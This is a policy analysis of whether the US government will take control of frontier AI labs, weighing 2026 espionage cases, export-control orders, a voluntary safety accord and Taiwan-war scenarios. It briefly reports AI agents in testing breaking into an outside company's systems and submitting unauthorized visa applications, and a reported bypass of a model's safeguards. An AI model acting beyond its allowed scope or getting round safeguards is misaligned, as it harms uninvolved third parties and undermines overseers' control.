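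The requirements come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. An AI system that monitors the company's network detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House, which can see that a state was responsible. The government adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team and watches the company more closely. The president also authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese company that now has the model. OpenBrain remains private and continues its research. The government gains more control only later in the story, after a leak about the safety of a newer model.

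*AI 2027* is a scenario, not evidence of what a real president would do. It is interesting because it predicts AI progress at least as fast as Aschenbrenner does and makes the theft very easy to act on, with prompt detection and an obvious culprit. Even so, the government in the scenario responds with better security and retaliation. Under the test set out earlier, this response alone would not make the forecast true, because OpenBrain still decides what to train and when to release it.

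### What the government did in real cases

None of the espionage cases that became public between 2024 and 2026 involved a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a foreign government, so we can't directly infer from them how Washington would respond to one. But they are evidence of what officials do when they believe a foreign power is after American AI.

The first was the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google since 2019. According to Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*, prosecutors accused him in March 2024 of uploading more than 500 files about Google's AI infrastructure to his personal accounts over a year. He allegedly got past Google's leak detection systems by copying text into a notes application and converting it to PDFs. He also allegedly gave his badge to a colleague so he would appear to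 be working at Google's offices while he was working for companies in China. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

The files Ding copied concerned the systems on which Google builds its models, so they were training methods in the broad sense, and Google took a long time to stop the copying. Both facts support Aschenbrenner. But Google investigated Ding itself and referred him to the police, and the government treated the matter as one man's crime and did not use it to take over security at Google.

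Chinese firms may also be copying American models without breaking in. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device* mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly accused Chinese labs of "distillation". A developer distils a strong model by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The copy is usually worse than the original, and the weights never leave the lab. Guards and isolated data centres would not prevent this as long as the lab sells access to the public. To stop it, the lab would have to check who its customers are and refuse some of them. If the government took over this screening, it would control who may use the model, so distillation could support the forecast better than break-ins do. By late 2026, though, the accusations had not led the government to take control of any lab.

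The OpenAI case came closest to the popular idea of espionage. On 30 September 2026, a team that searches OpenAI's offices for surveillance equipment found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, and that prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated, but the FBI's complaint identified it as a small circuit board that sells for $14, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

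Prosecutors later alleged that he was often in contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* notes that the complaint doesn't allege spying, and that prosecutors said he might have wanted to make money, help a foreign government, or both. His lawyers said he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was applying for citizenship, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. In late November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, and prosecutors asked the court to revoke it. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports the prosecutors' claim that investigators had found dozens of recordings, many of which might contain trade secrets. The allegations have not yet been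 tested at trial.

Investigators had the device, a suspect and his messages, but still couldn't say whether a state was behind it. Even tracing it to Saudi Arabia might not have led to a confrontation, because the kingdom is a business partner whose state-backed AI company, Humain, has invested $3 billion in xAI.

OpenAI's sweep found the recorder two days after Alfozan allegedly installed it, and the company then coordinated his dismissal with the FBI. But if prosecutors are right about the dozens of recordings, he had probably been recording for longer than two days, which makes the sweep less impressive.

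Senior officials treated the arrest as a matter of national security. The attorney general called the theft of superintelligence technology a serious threat, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why the United States had to win the race. But their actions were modest. Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that first met two days after the arrest became public. According to Frudd of The Epoch Times, the task force planned how to carry out a voluntary accord that technology executives had signed in September, commissioned a study of risks and set up committees. Clayton said that companies "need to be wary" of espionage, which suggests that he expected them to go on protecting themselves.

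The allegations around Nvidia in November 2026 were about chips. They began with press reports of a relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's extramarital affair could cause collateral damage* (2026) says that American intelligence officials had reportedly concluded that she spied for China. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and that the US attorney general said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

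The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed illegally routed Nvidia's chips to Chinese users, which Megaspeed denies. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that the department had announced no charges by mid-November. It also collects press reports, based on unnamed sources, that aides told President Trump about the relationship in October 2025 and that a classified memo about it circulated before his trip to China in May 2026. Trump has denied hearing about it at the time of the trip. If the reports are accurate, the president knew about a year before the public did and took no visible action, which weakens the idea that officials will act once they learn of a foreign operation.

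When the story came out, Huang resigned. Trump publicly called for his return, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after hearing from senior officials (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The government used its influence over who runs one of the most important companies in AI to restore the man whose conduct had raised the security concern. Reports that Trump was considering a federal stake in Nvidia described it mainly as a way to earn money for taxpayers.

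Congress was much less forgiving. Senators of both parties questioned Huang for nearly four hours on 3 December, and he admitted that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that national security "was jeopardized" and that any door through which advanced chips were reaching China "must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. House Democrats had already asked the Commerce Department to halt exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to Prothom Alo's *Trump's close ties to Nvidia's Huang scrutinised after foreign intelligence concerns*. Aschenbrenner predicts this kind of bipartisan anger, but these lawmakers wanted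 tighter export controls, which the government can impose without running Nvidia or any lab.

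## Sudden capability demonstrations as a trigger

Officials might also decide to take over the labs after seeing a model do something alarming. The Cairo Review puts this first in a list of four possible triggers. Its examples include a model that finds previously unknown software flaws and one that makes biological engineering much easier, especially if the developer itself says that a general release would be unsafe. The process would go roughly like this:

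1. A model shows a dangerous ability.
2. Officials see it or hear about it in a briefing.
3. They raise their estimate of how much is at stake.
4. They use whichever legal power is closest to hand.

The most readily available power may not suit the danger. An official who can restrict exports in an afternoon, but would need Congress to set up a licensing system, will probably restrict exports. Powers that work this quickly also tend to only stop things, whereas the Project would require the government to tell labs what to train, which takes staff, money and a plan.

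Officials' reaction probably depends on whether the demonstration is deliberate or accidental. A lab can give one deliberately by publishing test results or briefing the government. Officials then have time to think and a company willing to help, although they may suspect the company of advertising. An accident, in which a model does unintended harm, is harder to dismiss. It also makes the developer look incompetent, which supports Aschenbrenner's claim that private firms can't cope alone.

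A rival state's breakthrough would not be the fault of any American lab, and new controls might slow the American labs down. In July 2025 the White House saw AI as a race, mainly against China, and believed that a hands-off policy was the best way to win it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. An administration with this view might respond to a Chinese breakthrough by funding the labs and removing restrictions. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States created NASA, which bought much of its hardware from private companies rather than taking them over. The main events of 2026 were accidents or involved American models, so they are weak evidence of how Washington would react to a rival's breakthrough.

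### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The company said the model was better than humans at some cybersecurity tasks, and gave access only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos on simulated network attacks, so officials didn't have to rely entirely on claims from a company with a commercial interest in the model.

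The Trump administration changed course within weeks. Trump had begun his term by telling officials to scrap the Biden administration's rules on advanced AI. By 5 May, his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department also announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part in voluntary testing. The department soon took down its web page about the new agreements. The Cairo Review attributes the removal to a continuing debate inside the government.

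Officials took much longer to change their minds about the atomic bomb, so the speed of this reversal supports Aschenbrenner's view that governments can quickly come to take AI seriously. The Cairo Review argues that by withholding a model, Anthropic also conceded the main premise behind state control, that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That seems right, but Anthropic withheld the model without being ordered to, and officials have less reason to intervene when a lab holds back its own dangerous models.

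Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI testing a few hours before the ceremony on 21 May. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had called him to argue that the draft's 90-day review window would slow American labs against China, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a nearly identical order with a 30-day window on 2 June.

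Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, several agencies are to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only for some other reason, such as its knowledge of biology, would not count.

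All of this is voluntary, and the order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorize a mandatory licence or clearance before release. Unlike a nuclear plant, which has to admit inspectors, a lab can decline to take part, and the order gives officials no power to block a model that worries them. Declining may be difficult in practice, however. The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to advanced models and continuous consultation around major launches.

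### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after the order ruled out creating a licence requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one under a different law. On 12 June, the department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

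Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter, but others were involved in the decision. Sacks, who was no longer in the White House, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. According to Sacks, officials used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Cairo Review says that the NSA was probably involved too, and concludes that cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the process.

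Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. According to the statement, the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because the government hasn't published its evidence.

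The legal basis was also shaky. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses it. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. This one cited two authorities:

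- The first was a regulation on exports for military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered foreign nationals of every country, and didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.
- The second was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security.

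Both authorities apply to exports, and it isn't clear that Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable users receive answers to their questions, not the model's weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated this kind of cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

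The government's best reply is probably that access can amount to a transfer, because it lets a foreign lab distil the model. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules already exempt finished software from the restriction on showing technology to foreigners, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer the original code. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks particular answers, such as ones that help someone build hacking tools, might count as controlled technology, but a ban on all foreign use would still need further justification. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order.

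The dispute ended a week later. Officials had already let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Lutnick attached conditions, including that Anthropic look for and address security risks. According to Fortune (2026), he also said the government had worked with the company for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide on 1 July.

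For those 18 days, the government had operational control over who could use two of the most capable models in the world. It had no such control over other companies' models, and it didn't tell Anthropic what to train. But the ban on foreign employees came close to interfering with research, because it kept some of Anthropic's researchers away from the models. Rozenshtein points out that these might include people needed to fix the problem.

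This is the best evidence from 2026 that a demonstration can trigger real control, but the government's dispute with Anthropic may also have influenced the order. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove the company from his department. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, officials concerned only with the danger should have worried about OpenAI's model too. The government might have dealt informally with a company it was on good terms with.

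### The summer intrusions and the Accord

The summer's accidents involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks on their own. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI's agents were being tested for their abilities. In early August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had described how the agents coordinated, and that more hacks by AI agents were coming to light. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to MeriTalk (2026).

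These incidents look more serious than the Fable bypass. Anthropic said it knew of no harm from the bypass, while the OpenAI agents had attacked a real company that had nothing to do with the test. The incidents are also the kind of failure one would expect from Aschenbrenner's argument about private firms. Yet the government did less about them than about Fable.

On 4 August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss how it would vet new models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) links the meeting to the rogue agents, which may have added some urgency. But a meeting at about that time was likely anyway, because the June order had given officials 60 days, ending on 1 August, to design the vetting framework.

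Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know its details. This makes it difficult for outsiders to judge how much control the government has, because even a voluntary framework could work as a veto if the participants understood that a lab should wait for approval.

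On 29 September, technology executives signed the White House Accord, voluntary safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Companies that follow it set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee check that they are keeping their commitments. The government has less power under the Accord than an inspector would have, because the company chooses the auditor and the board committee answers to the company.

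### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't imply that superintelligence exists. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. His vice chairs come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, according to the Hindustan Times. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

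The task force's charter is much more modest than The Project, though the group might look like the beginnings of it because an intelligence chief is in charge and a defence secretary is taking part. According to press accounts cited by the Hindustan Times, the group is to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. It would also examine whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards. The group can recommend such a law, but only Congress can pass one, and some Democrats have complained that a task force is no substitute for enforceable rules.

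The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day countdown to its report, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so the report would be due around 12 February 2027. At the meeting, the group also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

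That week the leaders warned AI companies, in terms tougher than their charter, that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. Clayton said that officials had told Anthropic to help the organizations affected by its agents patch their systems, and to prevent a repeat. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, and he compared the government to a "cop on the beat". This is oversight backed by a threat, which Anthropic had good reason to take seriously after June. But Clayton was asking the company to deal with what its agents had done, and he left it to decide what to build next.

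In November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own to coordinate AI-related prosecutions and civil cases. Part of its job is to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force could increase the legal risk for people who misuse AI and companies that break existing law, but it has no authority to approve models.

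By early December the Super Intelligence Force had mainly produced a timetable for the Accord. It met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on. By 31 December the companies are to form internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will monitor models for unexpected behaviour. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have held a meeting of an independent board committee.

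The most recent demonstration came just before that meeting. On 30 November, Anthropic said an unreleased model had made progress on mathematical problems behind post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Two days later, three federal cybersecurity bodies announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption already in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. But one of them, the NSA, called the danger "significant" in a separate statement, ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* reports. It told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption.

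An AI system that weakens encryption is close to what Aschenbrenner has in mind when he writes about AI and national security. The official advice, however, was about fixing the encryption and put no limits on the models. The government can often repair a weakness that a model reveals, which is cheaper than running the company that found it and also helps against foreign models. The labs had also come forward themselves, so the Fable suspension had evidently not deterred them from sharing bad news.

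### Whether control ratchets upward

The Cairo Review expects soft nationalization to advance through crises like these. In its view, a dispute such as the one over Fable exposes a gap in the government's authority, and officials then press for new powers to fill it. This implies that the government would keep most of the powers it gains in each crisis. The main responses of 2026 provide a rough test of that prediction.

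| Date in 2026 | What had happened | What the government did | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic withheld Mythos | Signed testing agreements with three more companies | Voluntary oversight |
| 2 June | The same | Offered to test models for up to 30 days before release | Voluntary oversight |
| 12–30 June | Someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Cut off foreign access to two models | Temporary operational control over access, at one lab |
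| 4 August | Agents had broken into outside systems | Discussed an unpublished testing framework with labs | Apparently voluntary oversight |
| 29 September | The same | Obtained promises of internal controls and audits | Self-regulation |
| October | News broke of the visa applications | Told Anthropic to repair the damage, and began considering mandatory reporting | Informal oversight |
| 2 December | Labs disclosed discoveries about encryption | Advised faster upgrades | None |

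Government control peaked in June and then fell, even though the incidents became no less serious. The June order was weaker than the May draft because three businessmen persuaded the president that reviews would help China. On this evidence, the government handled most of the shocks through voluntary arrangements, and the one exception involved a company the administration was already fighting.

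A stronger version of the ratchet reading is that formal powers lapse but informal influence stays. Lutnick and every lab now know that a letter can take a frontier model offline in an evening. Labs may consult officials more often and delay releases that officials dislike, even if no one issues another order. The secrecy of the August framework makes this hard to rule out. It would be easier to judge if a lab refused to take part and released a powerful model anyway. If that lab faced no consequences, the arrangement would be voluntary.

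The shocks of 2026 were also fairly small. None is reported to have killed anyone or shut down a hospital or a power grid. A government that responds to a break-in with an accord might respond very differently to a week-long blackout, as its response to Covid suggests. The Accord could make a harsh response more likely, since the companies would have promised to control their models and failed, and officials could say they had tried the gentle option first. But officials could also tighten the Accord instead of taking over the companies, by making the audits compulsory or choosing the auditors themselves.

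What officials conclude from a demonstration matters as much as how much it frightens them. Most of the 2026 demonstrations presented AI as a hazard, like an unsafe aircraft, which governments usually handle with inspections, repairs and occasional groundings. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on officials seeing AI as a weapon that will decide who wins a war. They showed some interest in it as a weapon, since the NSA was reportedly using Mythos against Chinese networks, but the agency could do that as a customer. To make officials want to own AI, or at least direct its development, a demonstration would probably have to show an advantage over China that they couldn't get by buying access.

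The next formal step may come in February, when the Super Intelligence Force is due to report. If it recommends a legal duty to report incidents and Congress agrees, the government will gain a permanent power that it lacked before Mythos, which would partly vindicate The Cairo Review. But this would be oversight rather than nationalization, because the labs would still decide what to train, who may use it and when to release it.

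## War over Taiwan or another great-power crisis as a trigger

A major war could lead the US government to take control of AI labs even if officials didn't think superintelligence was close. They would only have to think that computing power was scarce, or that the armed forces couldn't do without the labs' models. A blockade or invasion of Taiwan could make computing power scarce, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. The military need could arise in any war with a great power, including a war with Russia that didn't affect Taiwan's factories.

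### How much the labs depend on Taiwan

Taiwan accounted for nearly two-thirds of the world's semiconductor output in 2025, according to DW, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produced over 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Taiwan's share is smaller if "advanced" covers all chips at 7 nanometres and below (smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing processes). Taipei Times (2023) reported a forecast that this share would fall from 80 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2026. But that category includes many phone and laptop chips, so TSMC's share of AI chips is a better guide to what AI labs would lose in a war over Taiwan.

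TSMC is also building factories in Arizona. The first reached high-volume production in late 2024, according to Michigan Public (2025). In early 2026 it was the only one of six planned factories in operation, and Arizona will need time before it supplies a substantial share of the chips, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, to cover a total of 12 factories and packaging plants, according to NIST (2026), the federal standards institute. Most of these plants won't help if a war comes soon. The research firm IDC forecasts, according to SemiMedia, that contract chipmaking capacity will grow by 8.4 percent a year in the United States between 2025 and 2029, and by 2.8 percent a year in Taiwan. That is total growth of about 38 percent and 12 percent, but the United States starts from a much lower level.

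Some of the Arizona output already has buyers outside AI. The Hilltop (2026), a student newspaper, reports that Apple planned to buy more than 100 million chips from the site in 2026. In an emergency the government could tell the factory to make AI chips instead, but those chips would still need packaging, which joins several chips into one working unit. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that companies do most of this packaging in Taiwan too, and that moving the supply chain to the United States will take years.

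### Rationing computing power

At first, a blockade of Taiwan would only stop American labs from growing, because data centres could keep using the chips they already have. But labs plan their next models assuming they will have many more chips, and customer demand keeps rising, so a fixed supply would soon become a shortage. This would happen whether or not the United States fought for Taiwan, so even a president who stayed out of the war would have to decide how to respond to the shortage.

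The government could let the price of computing power rise. The Pentagon could afford to outbid most customers, and if its needs were small compared with the total supply, it might buy what it wanted. Rationing would be more likely if high prices threatened hospitals, banks and power companies that had come to depend on AI, or if the armed forces needed far more computing power than cloud companies could free up by raising prices.

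Rationing chips could give the government a lot of control over a lab without changing its owners, board or staff. A lab that needed official permission to use many chips at once would in effect need permission to train a frontier model. To decide between competing requests, officials would have to ask what each lab wanted to train and why. They could give their orders to the cloud company that owns the chips rather than to the lab.

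The government might also ration computing power without getting involved in these choices. It could take a fixed share of everyone's chips for defence and let the labs use the rest as they liked.

### What would happen to a lab

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lab uses 600,000 chips for training and research and 400,000 to serve customers. It had planned to double both over the next year, but a blockade cuts off its supply of new chips. The government then directs a quarter of the lab's chips, 250,000, to defence. That leaves the lab with 750,000 chips for its own work and its customers, instead of the 2 million it had planned to have.

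| How the lab responds | Chips for training and research | Chips for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Protects its customers | 350,000 (down 42%) | 400,000 |
| Protects its training | 600,000 | 150,000 (down 63%) |
| Cuts both equally | 450,000 (down 25%) | 300,000 (down 25%) |

Suppose the lab's next model would have taken 100 days to train on the 1.2 million chips it had planned to use. If training time depends only on the number of chips, training would take 200 days on 600,000 chips and about 343 days on 350,000. Protecting its customers could therefore delay the model by more than half a year. If the lab protected training instead, it would lose most of its ability to earn money, just when a war had frightened investors. It might then need public money, and the government might ask for shares in return. Rationing could lead to partial government ownership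 even if nobody had intended it.

Even if the lab kept 400,000 chips for customers, those chips would meet only half the demand if customers wanted twice as much service by the end of the year, unless the lab found ways to run its models on fewer chips. It would probably raise prices, limit how much each customer could use, or move people to smaller models. If 5 percent of the original million chips also failed and the government still insisted on its 250,000, a lab that kept 400,000 for customers would end the year with 300,000 for training, half of what it started with.

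The order alone wouldn't make the forecast true, because the lab would still decide what to do with its remaining chips. If officials also had to approve every large training run at every lab, the forecast would be partly true.

A government that took a quarter of the chips from each of four labs this size would have a million chips. That would make it the largest developer by chip count, since each lab would have 750,000 left. It could use the chips to start The Project, but it would still need model weights and researchers. The chips would also be in different data centres, which would make it harder to train one model on all of them.

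The shortage might also make officials more worried about China. Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips. If Chinese labs could keep getting new chips while American labs couldn't, the American lead would shrink, and officials would have more reason to concentrate the remaining computing power in one programme. But a long shortage would probably delay AGI in the United States, possibly beyond the end of 2028.

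### What the armed forces would demand

Armed forces that use a commercial model for planning or intelligence analysis need to know that it will keep working. The company might withdraw it over a disagreement, run short of computing power, or change it in a way that breaks the military's software. Contracts are the usual way to handle these risks in peacetime, but in a great-power war officials would want priority access and would be reluctant to let the company stop supplying the model.

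They could get most of this without controlling the lab. The lab could put a copy of the weights on military computers, and a priority order could require it to support that copy before serving other customers. That would only compel the lab to provide a service, and it could go on selling the model to everyone else.

However, the government might not want everyone else to have the model. If the model gave American forces an advantage at finding flaws in enemy networks, officials would worry about foreign customers using it and about enemies distilling it through ordinary accounts, and they might delay its public release. If the armed forces then needed abilities that customers didn't care about, they would want a say in training as well. Each demand would be easy to defend in wartime, and together they would let the government decide who can use the model, when it is released and how it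 is trained, which are the three decisions that matter for the forecast.

Dependence on the labs also gives officials a reason to be careful about taking them over. A wartime takeover could drive away the researchers who maintain a system the armed forces are using, or disrupt that work by putting new managers in charge. If a lab does what the Pentagon asks, taking it over adds risk and may not gain the Pentagon much.

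### The war with Iran

Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026, and hours later the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Duffy writes that Anthropic's tools helped with the bombing and were still running across the Pentagon's classified systems as the war went on. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company immediately, but gave his own department six months to replace its tools. A senior defence official had told Axios before the negotiating deadline that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" them.

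The military used a commercial model in a war and couldn't quickly remove it, but this doesn't show that it would have been unable to fight without the model. Duffy doesn't say what the tools did in the attack or how much worse the attack would have gone if they had failed. A six-month transition could mean that the tools were essential, or just that large organizations change software slowly.

The war didn't bring the closer control that the access argument predicts. The Pentagon had threatened to compel Anthropic to serve it, but excluded the company instead. Compulsion was less necessary because Amodei had already offered to help the military switch suppliers without disrupting its operations. OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Pentagon, on the eve of the war. OpenAI said the contract barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and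 high-stakes automated decisions, and allowed it to terminate the deal if the government broke the terms. Dubach found that by 21 May the government had not used the Defense Production Act to set up a government AGI project.

The Iran case is weak evidence about a war with China. Iran has no frontier lab, so American officials didn't have to fear losing the war because of a few months' lost AI progress. Iran also could not blockade Taiwan. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because another lab was willing to take the work and had enough computing power. In a war over Taiwan, every lab might be short of chips, and six months could be longer than the decisive part of the fighting. A president might then prefer to force the existing supplier to stay.

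Officials were angry with a lab whose product they were about to use in the war, but they had alternatives to taking it over and responded by changing suppliers. A great-power war is more likely to lead to a takeover if it removes those alternatives.

### How likely a war over Taiwan is

In their 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, published on 18 March, American intelligence agencies judged that China doesn't plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and has no "fixed timeline" for unification. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), they also judged that Chinese officials recognize an amphibious invasion would be "extremely challenging" and carry a high risk of failure. The Pentagon's assessment in late 2025 was less relaxed. It said China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, according to Defense News' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan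 in 2027* (2026). The two assessments are compatible, because an army can prepare for a war that its leaders don't plan to start. But The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes that the agencies didn't explain their reasoning in the public version of the new assessment, which came out as Trump was taking a more conciliatory tone towards China.

By October, US officials thought an invasion before 2028 was unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They thought that anti-corruption campaigns had set back China's armed forces and that Beijing was hoping for a better result in Taiwan's 2028 election. If the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party wins again, China may then consider force. The danger could therefore increase in the last year of Aschenbrenner's forecast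 window.

CFR's *Middle East Conflict, Russia-Ukraine War, and U.S.-Venezuela Tensions Are Top* describes a survey of more than 600 American foreign-policy experts about the conflicts to watch in 2026. The experts rated a severe Taiwan crisis that draws in the United States as medium likelihood and high impact, according to The Nation Thailand's *Global flashpoints*. They gave armed clashes between Russia and a NATO member the same ratings. The survey covered only that year and included crises short of war.

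In autumn 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, put the chance of a full-scale Chinese blockade of Taiwan at 40 percent before 2030 and 70 percent before 2035, but gave only a 13 percent chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan before 2030. The blockade forecast is the relevant one for the chip supply, because China could stop shipments without landing troops. If the risk were the same every month, 40 percent before 2030 would imply about a 22 percent chance of a blockade between early December 2026 and the end of 2028. That is probably too high, because fewer than 100 people made the forecast, and they did so before the spring's intelligence assessment and the year's summits. Even at 22 percent, the chance of a government takeover of the labs by this route would be only 11 percent if half of such blockades led to one.

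### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At their September meeting, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). As of 17 November, no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

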